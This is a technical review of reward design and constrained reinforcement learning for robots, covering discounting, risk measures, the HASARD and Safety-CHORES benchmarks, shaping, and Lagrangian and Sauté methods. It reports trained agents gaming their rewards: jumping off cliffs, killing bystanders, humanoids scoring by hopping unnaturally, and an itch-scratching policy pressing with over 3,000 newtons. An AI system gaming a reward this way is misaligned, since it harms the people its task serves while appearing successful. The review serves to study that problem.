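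Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that setting $\gamma$ close to 1 sharply increases the variance of learning updates, which makes training slow and unstable. A time limit also creates pressure to hurry, even without discounting. An agent that has 60 seconds to collect as many items as it can loses reward with every detour.

A trained agent faced a similar choice between two routes in a simulated task in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). Its movements were partly random, and it could reach its goal by passing between two pits of lava or by going round them. It went between the pits when the designers allowed a failure probability of up to 20%, but went round them when the limit was 5%.

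### Rare disasters and the average

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average return, so the penalty for an accident counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose the short route now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death. The robot would still take it even if a designer set the penalty at 100, a hundred times the value of the goal, because the average loss would be 0.1 while the short route gains about 0.145 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty must exceed about 145 before the robot avoids the short route.

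An accident also has to occur during training before the penalty can have any effect. If accidents happen in 1 in 1,000 episodes on the short route, an update that uses 500 of those episodes has about a 61% chance of including no accidents. In such an update, the short route appears to carry no accident penalty. When an accident does occur, PPO's clipping limits how far that update can move the policy away from the short route.

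Moghimi and colleagues give a small worked example of what averaging does. An agent on a grid picks one of six targets at different distances. One target, four moves away, pays 70 or nothing with equal probability. Another, eight moves away, always pays 20. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted averages are 17.92 and 4.19, and the gamble has the highest average of all six targets. An agent can avoid it by maximising a risk-averse measure instead, such as the entropic risk

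$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big].$$

The exponential is largest when the return $G$ is small, so bad outcomes dominate the result, especially as $\beta$ increases. With $\beta = 1.5$, the gamble's value drops to 0.46, so the guaranteed 20, still worth 4.19, becomes the best choice.

But this only protects against bad outcomes that affect the return. If the reward is 1 for the mug and does not depend on what happens to the child, an episode that injures the child has the same return as one that doesn't, and making the agent more risk-averse won't lead it to favour the one without the injury.

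### Harm that is out of view or comes later

A robot that turns away from a low table and then reverses may hit the table without any camera showing the collision. Even a penalty for the collision would be hard to learn from, because the images before the collision might look the same as those before a safe manoeuvre. Unless the policy remembers the table, it can respond only to the average risk of reversing from similar views.

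Harm can also occur after the task ends. The return counts rewards only up to the last step $T$, so if an episode ends when the robot lifts a pan off the hob, a fire that starts ten minutes later does not affect the return. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) considers this case especially important for long tasks, because a task can meet its success condition and still leave a person, appliance or object in a dangerous state. It recommends checking safety throughout the episode and again at the end, including whether jobs such as turning off an appliance or returning a tool to someone authorised to have it have been done.

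Discounting also shrinks the penalty for harm late in an episode. If the harm on the short route happens at step 90 instead of the first step, the break-even value with $\gamma = 0.99$ rises from about 2.9 to about 7.1. Measuring harm separately from reward doesn't fix this if the measure is also discounted. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that a discounted measure of risk gives more weight to errors in the near future, and suggests keeping an undiscounted estimate alongside it.

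General-purpose models often overlook delayed harm as well. In the household tasks of *IS-Bench*, an older model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 81.3% of tasks but did so safely in only 33.8%. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested agents on hazardous instructions, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within reach of a baby. Agents caused harm in 61.1% of the poisoning episodes, refused in 6.7%, and mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. They caused harm in 8.6% of the electrical episodes, partly because they refused more than half of those instructions and partly because they rarely managed to get a tool tip into a socket. Nobody trained these agents on rewards for the tasks, so the results don't show what reward training would do. But hazardous instructions are a problem for any task reward, because a perfect check for "bottle next to baby" would reward the harm itself.

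### Six Doom tasks in which harm is avoidable

To measure how much harm a task reward produces, researchers need tasks in which success does not require harm. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) provides six, built with the engine of Doom, a first-person shooter. The agent sees only a small colour image of the view ahead. An episode lasts up to 2,100 time steps, or one minute of play, and each task has three levels of difficulty. The designers made sure that the agent can always avoid costs.

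They trained PPO on the reward alone for 500 million steps and repeated this with five random seeds:

| Task | Reward for | Cost for | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons | Carrying too much weight | 9.68 | 109.30 | 1.99 | 118.22 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Health lost on lava | 51.64 | 172.93 | 42.20 | 347.77 |
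| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up harmful items | 50.78 | 52.44 | 53.16 | 68.27 |
| Collateral Damage | Killing enemies | Killing neutral characters | 78.61 | 41.06 | 34.86 | 84.44 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Health lost in falls | 243.42 | 475.62 | 487.17 | 894.22 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Exploding barrels | Killing neutral characters, losing health | 29.67 | 14.28 | 49.36 | 23.72 |

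The units differ between tasks, so a cost of 41 in one row isn't comparable with 109 in another. The benchmark's default cost limits are 50 for Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and 5 for the other three tasks. PPO's costs on level 1 were about 2 to 10 times those limits. In Collateral Damage, the PPO agent killed about one neutral character for every two enemies. On level 3, which has fewer enemies and more neutral characters, it killed more than twice as many neutral characters as enemies.

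Precipice Plunge makes it possible to reconstruct what the agent did. It earns 0.05 points for each unit of depth, and a fall of $d$ units costs

$$D = 0.1\,(d - 96) \quad\text{if } d > 96, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The steps on level 1 are 24 units high, low enough for an agent to walk down unhurt. PPO's reward of 243.42 corresponds to a descent of about 4,870 units. A single fall from that height would take away about 477 points of health, and the measured average loss was 475.62. PPO had learned to jump straight to the bottom, and the researchers' maps of its movements confirm this.

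The staircase gives the same total reward before discounting, but more slowly. HASARD uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and repeats each action for four frames, so a reward that arrives ten seconds later is worth only about two fifths as much. Taking the stairs would have sacrificed very little reward. When Tomilin and colleagues subtracted cost from reward, PPO reached a reward of 237.72 with a cost of 0.69, giving up about 2% of the reward to avoid nearly all the damage. The same penalty worked much less well on other tasks.

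A variant of Armament Burden supports the idea that agents learn to avoid harm when it reduces their reward. In the standard version, an overloaded agent slows down but can still deliver its weapons, whereas in the variant it loses them all. PPO still received no cost signal in the variant, but it learned to avoid heavy weapons and earned a reward of 13.97. Losing reward does not always teach an agent to avoid harm, however. When a damaging fall ended the episode in Precipice Plunge, PPO kept jumping and collected 38.40 points for the first leap, although a safe way down would have earned far more.

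HASARD's tasks are designed so that greedy play is harmful, so the results don't estimate how often reward-only training causes harm elsewhere. They show that an agent can earn a high and accurate reward while doing a great deal of avoidable damage.

### Harm done while learning

The table's costs are for trained policies and exclude those incurred during training. Training for 500 million steps is equivalent to at least 238,000 full episodes, or 165 days of continuous play. Unsafe actions during training harm nobody in Doom, but *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that a single unsafe contact can do damage on a real robot.

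A better reward doesn't prevent harm during training. Suppose the designer in the two-route example adds a penalty of 5 for each accident, well above the break-even value of 2.9. The robot will eventually learn to take the safe route, but only by trying the short one and sometimes causing an accident. A thousand tries of the short route would cause an expected 50 accidents.

Even agents that end up safe can pass through a harmful phase. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where one agent went in Remedy Rush as it trained under a limit on cost. It first wandered randomly and bumped into walls, then adopted a risky strategy with high reward and high cost. After that it became overly cautious and hardly moved, and it only later found a way to get a lot of reward within the limit.

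Penalising every mistake severely can also stop an agent from learning the task at all, which researchers call the safe exploration problem. In a version of Remedy Rush with severe consequences for any violation, PPO earned a reward of 18.09 without a cost signal, but only 0.01 with costs subtracted from its reward. The agent avoided harmful items by collecting almost nothing.

### Household robots before and after reward-only training

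HASARD has no untrained or imitation-trained agent to compare with PPO, so its results can't show whether training on the task reward made behaviour worse. Safety-CHORES, a household benchmark introduced in *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), allows that comparison. The mug-fetching task in *ShieldVLA* comes from this benchmark. Its tasks require a robot to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn, within 600 steps. The test uses 171 to 200 simulated houses per task, none of which the robot saw in training.

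The benchmark looks for five hazards:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections:** it disturbs breakable items close to the one it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it dislodges something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The simulator identifies these objects by giving each one a tiny push and checking whether it moves.
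- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something it should leave alone, such as a lit stove.

Each violation adds 1 to the cumulative cost. A violation that unfolds over several steps counts once, at its last step.

SPOC-DINOv2 is a policy trained only by imitation. FLaRe starts from the same policy and adds reinforcement learning for task success, with no penalty for harm. Zhang and colleagues measured both:

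| Task | Success, SPOC-DINOv2 | Success, FLaRe | Cost, SPOC-DINOv2 | Cost, FLaRe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Find an object | 0.430 | 0.822 | 13.50 | 12.36 |
| Pick up an object | 0.860 | 0.912 | 10.29 | 7.08 |
| Find and pick up (fetch) | 0.140 | 0.605 | 13.97 | 43.36 |

On the fetch task, the longest of the three, success more than quadrupled and safety cost roughly tripled. On the other two tasks, success rose and safety cost fell somewhat. Reward-only training therefore doesn't always make a robot more harmful. A more competent robot may finish sooner and bump into fewer things, which improves safety as a by-product, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

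The fetch result does not show that imitation is safe, either. Two other versions of SPOC, trained by imitation with different image encoders, had fetch costs of 32.41 and 41.39 while succeeding no more often than SPOC-DINOv2. The choice of imitation model made almost as much difference to cost as the reinforcement learning did. Measured per completed fetch, cost fell with reinforcement learning, from about 100 to about 72, because SPOC-DINOv2 completed so few. But damage per attempt probably matters more to someone who lives with the robot.

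Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions, which they could hardly ever complete. FLaRe's cost averaged 71.68 per episode, compared with 14.63 for SPOC. If FLaRe's episodes ran to the 600-step limit, that is about one violation every eight steps. Greater success can't explain the difference, since both robots nearly always failed. Most likely, the reward gave FLaRe no reason to fail safely, because a failed attempt earns nothing for success whether the robot stops or rams a door until time runs out. FLaRe's costs also tended to be higher in failed episodes on the ordinary tasks, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success.

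This comparison covers only one pair of models in one simulator. The impossible tasks were also unlike anything in training, so part of the gap may reflect how each policy handles unfamiliar instructions. Reinforcement learning as such is not the cause, since a third policy, which Zhang and colleagues trained from the same starting point with a limit on cost, averaged 2.20 on the impossible tasks.

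## Why there is no general rule for designing a safe reward

Training for task success alone roughly tripled the safety cost of a household robot on the fetch task, so its designer would need to change the reward. Researchers have proved many results about what such changes can and cannot do. But the guarantees that would help most depend on a list of the environment's states and hazards, which nobody has for an open world.

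### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose a robot earns 0.1 points whenever it moves closer to the mug and loses nothing when it moves away. It can step back and forth in front of the mug and collect more than it would by picking the mug up. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of reward shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the mug. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

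$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each state between the first and last is added when the robot arrives and subtracted with the same discount when it leaves, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot can't change where it started, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

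The same cancellation occurs with a potential meant to keep the robot away from danger. Suppose the potential is −10 within a metre of a child and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot loses 9.9 points when it comes close. When it moves away on the next step, it gains 10, which is worth 9.9 after discounting. Squeezing past the child therefore carries no net penalty, and the robot in the two-route example would still take the short route. This kind of shaping can help a robot learn sooner, but if the best policy under the original reward is unsafe, that policy remains the best after shaping.

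Potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee faster learning either. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to collect four flags in a small grid before reaching a goal. The agent learned far more slowly with a potential based on the number of flags collected than with a plain penalty of 1 per step. The potentials were negative, so the shaping term $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ was positive even when the agent made no progress, which made familiar moves look better than untried ones.

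Many newer systems revise the shaping while the agent learns, for example as its value estimates improve. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods. The classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, and it holds for changing ones only under further conditions because the shaping rewards may no longer cancel. If a robot enters a state when the state's potential is 5 and leaves after an update has lowered it to 3, two points remain uncancelled, before discounting. Training from stored experience can cause the same mismatch if the stored rewards use an old potential. The classical guarantee, which Bahrpeyma describes as one of "safety", means only that the best policy stays the same. The comparison is analytical, so it adds no new evidence from long tasks learned from pixels.

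### Almost any simplified reward can be exploited

To make an unsafe optimum safe, a designer has to change how the reward ranks policies. It would be convenient if a rough version of the right reward were good enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is. They compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer cares about, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

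$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average return. Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

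That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. It scores 0.6 on both rewards. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse on the true reward.

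Skalse and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, if neither the proxy nor the true reward rates all policies equally, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, there are at least two actions, the agent can reach every state, and rewards depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

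The proof relies on writing a policy's average return as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. Return is therefore linear in these visit counts. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set has room for a shift in any direction. Looking only at policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies also include an open set.

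For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that some unhackable, non-equivalent proxy always exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. The same paper proves a matching impossibility result for learned simulators. Neural networks fall in between. Their weights vary continuously, so training doesn't choose from a finite list, but a network may be unable to make every small change that the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues give examples of intermediate policy sets that have such a proxy and others that don't.

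If the true reward is mugs fetched minus damage done, and the proxy counts only mugs, the two rank policies differently. Under the theorem's conditions, the proxy is therefore hackable, however accurately it counts mugs. Skalse and colleagues draw this conclusion about narrow task rewards in general.

They acknowledge, though, that the definition is strict. A single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it or the loss would be trivial. Whether training finds such a pair is an empirical question. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and observed reward hacking in five.

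*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable only if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. This definition makes positive guarantees possible, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the proxy its method repairs is not hackable under it. But a proxy could count as unhackable even if optimising it made a robot break more glasses than the base policy does, as long as the robot also fetched enough extra mugs. How many mugs are enough depends on how the true reward weighs mugs against glasses, which the designer still has to decide.

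### Some tasks have no reward that expresses them

Some tasks have no true reward for the designer to approximate, although the discussion so far has assumed one. The standard kind of reward, a *Markov* reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position. Another, with two states and two actions, is to take a different action in each state, no matter which action goes with which state.

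A household version of the two-action task shows the problem. A robot visits the front door and then the back door, and must lock exactly one of them, so that the other can serve as a fire exit. It doesn't matter which. If the state records only which door the robot is at, its return is the reward for what it does at the front door plus the discounted reward for what it does at the back. The returns of the four policies must then satisfy

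$$J(\text{lock, open}) + J(\text{open, lock}) = J(\text{lock, lock}) + J(\text{open, open}).$$

If both correct policies scored higher than both wrong ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward can rank both correct policies above both wrong ones.

The designer can fix this by adding a record of the front door to the state. But in a long open-world task, it is hard to know in advance which events to record. Whether a knife is safe to use on salad depends on whether it cut raw chicken earlier, and the current camera image may not show that. A reward could depend on the entire history, but Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that such a reward may be impractical to learn from.

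These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with about four states and three actions, and in nearly every configuration, no reward could express some of the sets. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later derived exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what remains possible for the agent.

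Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finite, fully known environments that either constructs a reward expressing the task or reports that none exists. They tested it in a small grid containing a fire, where the acceptable policies were extremely cautious and took sideways actions next to the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's behaviour matched the acceptable policies closely but imperfectly.

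The algorithm needs the probability of every transition. It also works for a finite list of known environments, if one reward suits them all. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward tuned to one kitchen may therefore fail in another, however carefully it was designed for the first.

### How large a penalty must be

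Subtracting a penalty for harm requires putting a number on that harm. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". If the aim is to make accidents as rare as possible, however much the task suffers, a formula can supply the number. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives one for tasks without discounting, in which every episode ends in either an ordinary end state or an unsafe one. In its smallest example, the agent can reach the unsafe state in one step or the goal in two, and each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1. The agent goes to the unsafe state to save time if the penalty there is no larger than for an ordinary step, but takes the longer route to the goal if it is more than 2.

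For larger environments, their bound on the reward for entering an unsafe state is

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$, the diameter, is the longest time that any policy is expected to take to end the episode from any starting state, counting only policies that are sure to end it eventually. It matters because a long safe route can cost a lot of reward, and the penalty has to exceed whatever the agent could save by having an accident.

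$C$, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If careful behaviour lowers the risk of an accident only slightly, the penalty must be very large to make that small reduction worth the effort. With ordinary rewards between −0.1 and 1 and $D = 600$, the bound is −1,320 when $C = 0.5$ and −13,200 when $C = 0.05$.

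Giving unsafe states any reward below the bound guarantees that the best policy minimises the chance of ending in one. A milder penalty is sometimes enough, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that none is. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between a safe exit with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit, and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is −1, but the agent already prefers the safe exit when the unsafe one has a reward of −0.5.

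In an open world, nobody knows $D$ or $C$. Computing them would require following every policy from every state, and a new staircase or locked door could change both. Setting a very large penalty to allow for this uncertainty slows learning, and the Doom agent that collected almost nothing is an extreme example. Methods with a multiplier adjust the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance.

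The practical version of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' method estimates the penalty from the lowest and highest returns the agent has learned to expect, which amounts to assuming $C = 1$. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It failed much less often than ordinary training and two constrained methods, but earned less reward. The robot sensed its surroundings through simulated distance readings, not a camera, and any collision ended the episode. The theory requires unsafe events to end the episode, but most household damage wouldn't end one, because a robot can break a glass and carry on. The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad, although its developers point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

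### How rewards turn out in practice

Without a general rule, people mostly design rewards by trial and error, which can cause problems that aren't visible in the finished reward. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 finding by Booth and colleagues that designers can end up with rewards that suit one learning algorithm too closely. They also cite a 2023 warning from Knox and colleagues that improvised reward shaping can change which policy is best.

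Vasan and colleagues tested a much simpler reward, −1 at every step until the robot reaches its goal. On a simulated arm, they compared it with a reward that also depended on the arm's distance from the target. The arm learned faster with the distance-based reward, but the final policies trained on the simple reward reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. With the simple reward, four real robots also learned to reach goals from camera images within two to three hours.

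These results support rewarding an agent for reaching a goal and letting it learn how to get there. They don't show how to make the agent safe, because a reward of −1 per step includes no penalty for harm and always favours finishing sooner. The approach also requires an untrained robot to reach the goal by chance fairly often, about 10 times in 20,000 steps by the researchers' rule of thumb. That is unlikely when the goal is to reach a mug in an unfamiliar house.

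Systems such as Eureka and the Reward Design Agent use a language model to do the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots with equal training budgets. In one run, a model wrote eight plausible rewards for pressing a button, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices drawn from existing methods and their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

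- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback given to the language model
- ranking candidate rewards by task success
- showing the model a history of four earlier turns

A search through only 24 configurations combined simple choices into two new methods that outperformed all six. This gives designers some useful evidence about how to search for a reward. But the search improves whatever score it uses, and the scores were often poor measures of good behaviour.

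Two of the researchers watched videos of the policies and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so as they would expect. Their ratings of completion correlated well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but less well on tasks that involved helping a patient (0.36) and on humanoid tasks (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. Simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well.

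One policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this would cause severe pain. The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom wrote the paper, but the simulator measured the force, so that figure doesn't depend on their judgement.

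### Recipes with stated assumptions

Zhou and colleagues offer something close to a rule. The designer sorts states into obstacles, background and goals, and chooses rewards such that

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. Reaching the goal must be better than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worse. Giving the obstacle the lowest reward and the goal the highest, as most people would, isn't enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of −0.9 per background step makes endless wandering worth −9, so an agent might prefer to end the episode in lava for −1. Of 1,000 random rewards with this ordering, 90.5% led to a policy that another policy beat outright.

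The inequality guarantees that no other policy will have at least as good a chance of having reached the goal and of having avoided obstacles at every moment, and a strictly better chance of either at some moment. The proof assumes that goals and obstacles both end the episode. The inequality can be applied without knowing how actions change the state, which makes it unusually practical. It doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In the two-route example, one route is quicker and the other is safer, so neither is better on both measures and a tiered reward may lead to either. Any unlisted hazard also counts as background.

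Adding tiers for subgoals makes the required rewards grow quickly. For five tiers and $\gamma = 0.999$, the penalty in the worst tier must be more than a billion times the penalty in the tier just below the goal. Zhou and colleagues trained agents from images in three small grid worlds, and the agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with the two alternatives tested. When they varied the number of tiers, they had to lower $\gamma$ to 0.5 to keep the numbers manageable. In one world, using more than five tiers made learning worse. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward 20 steps away is worth about a millionth of its value, so the method would need changes before it could work on a task of thousands of steps.

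Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, drops the reward altogether. In this November paper, the designer chooses a measurable quantity $q$, such as a lander's descent speed, and writes a formula for its recommended value $\tilde q(s)$ in each state. Training then scores each action by how much closer it brings the quantity to that value:

$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(\tilde q(s)-q(s)\big)^2 - \tfrac12\big(\tilde q(s)-q(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

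If the lander is falling at 2 metres per second and the recommended speed is 1, an action that slows it to 1.5 scores 0.375. The agent gets this feedback immediately, without waiting for the episode to end.

In a task where they flew through gaps in eight barriers, agents trained this way reached 90% success in about 4,200 steps, compared with 10,000 for PPO, and stayed further from the edges. With a simulated arm under gravity and random disturbances, they succeeded in 95.2% of episodes, compared with 9.8% for the best reward-trained method. Their lander touched down more softly than PPO's in still air (0.65 metres per second compared with 0.98) but harder in wind (0.74 compared with 0.56).

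Yang offers no formal guarantee. The agents received positions and velocities directly, and the tasks were short. A camera-based robot would first have to estimate these quantities from images. Someone would also need to know what values to recommend, which is feasible for landing speed but much harder for tidying a stranger's kitchen.

### How much guidance designers have

In small, fully known environments, an algorithm can construct a suitable reward or show that none exists, so the claim by Wu and colleagues that reward design "lacks principled guidance" is too strong for those settings. It largely holds for long visual tasks in open worlds. Designers of such tasks can still use potential-based shaping to speed up learning without changing the best policy, and can check that wandering forever earns no more total reward than reaching the goal and no less than having an accident. Neither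 step identifies hazards the designer missed, and none of the formal guarantees has been tested successfully on a long task learned from pixels.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before anyone uses it. They also suggest alternatives to relying on a reward alone, such as training under a separate limit on harm.

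## Training under an explicit limit on harm

A designer who subtracts a penalty for harm has to say how much reward a broken glass or a hurt child is worth. With an explicit limit, the designer says how much harm to allow, and training finds the weight. Researchers usually write this as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which asks for the policy with the highest average return among those that keep average cost within a budget $d$:

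$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's average return and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average cost per episode. A robot can also have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for touching a hot stove, each with its own budget.

### From a budget to a weight

Most methods combine the two quantities in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

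The weight $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sauté RL* why this expression captures the limit. Suppose that, for each policy, $\lambda$ is chosen to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ drives $\mathcal{L}$ towards minus infinity. If the policy is under budget, $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J_R$. The policy with the highest worst-case $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

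Training works in the other order, improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and then adjusting $\lambda$. According to *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), both orders give the same optimal value under Slater-type conditions, which require some policy to stay strictly below the budget.

In Lagrangian PPO, the simplest version, a second critic predicts cost in the same way that the first predicts return. With $\lambda$ held fixed, PPO improves

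$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)}{1+\lambda}$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from causing huge changes to the network. The algorithm then measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ of recent episodes and updates the multiplier with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

With a cost budget of 50 and $\alpha = 0.01$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 if the average cost of recent episodes is 60 and falls by 0.1 if it is 40.

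### The two routes under a 1% budget

In the two-route example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route has a value of 0.366 and a 5% chance of hurting a child, while the safe route has a value of 0.221. If the designer allows harm in 1% of episodes on average, then $d = 0.01$. A robot that takes the short route with probability $p$ causes harm in a fraction $0.05p$ of episodes, so $p$ can be at most 0.2. Because the short route has the higher value, the best policy within the limit takes it one time in five, which gives an average value of about 0.250.

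The multiplier settles near the break-even penalty of about 2.9. At exactly that value, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the multiplier alone does not determine the one-in-five mixture.

This makes training unsteady. Suppose the policy switches routes completely whenever $\lambda$ crosses 2.9. While it takes the short route, harm exceeds the budget by 4 percentage points and $\lambda$ rises by $0.04\alpha$ per update. While it takes the safe route, $\lambda$ falls by $0.01\alpha$ per update. The robot therefore spends about one update in five on the short route, and harm averages 1% over training, as intended. But no single policy mixes the routes in that proportion, and if training stops while the policy favours the short route, the resulting robot squeezes past the child every time. A neural network changes more gradually, but it can swing in the same way.

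Even the ideal policy hurts a child in about 100 of every 10,000 episodes. It takes the short route as often as the budget allows, since leaving budget unused brings no reward. Limiting the average cost also ignores how harm is distributed across episodes. With a budget of 5, an agent may incur a cost of 5 in every episode, or nothing in 99 episodes and 500 in the next. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stays in its lane only on average.

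Many papers also discount cost, which loosens the limit for late harm. If the harm on the short route came at step 90, its discounted average would be about 0.02 instead of 0.05. The robot could then take the short route about half the time, and the true rate of harm would be about 2.5%. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) avoids this by using undiscounted episode costs for the limit.

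### Limits on single episodes

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", gives every episode its own budget and adds what remains of it to the state. Leaving out discounting, the remaining budget $z$ changes as follows:

$$z_0 = d,\qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

The agent receives its normal reward while the remaining budget $z$ is at least zero and a large penalty at every step after that. Because the policy receives $z$ as an input, it can become more careful as the budget runs down. The starting budget is also an input, so one policy can work with several budgets.

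In the two-route example, a budget of 0.01 for each episode rules out the short route, because a single injury counts as 1. In theory, an infinite penalty makes the best policy stay within budget in every episode, if some policy can. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate. Once the agent exceeds the budget, the penalty also stays the same whatever it does next, so it has no incentive to limit further damage in that episode.

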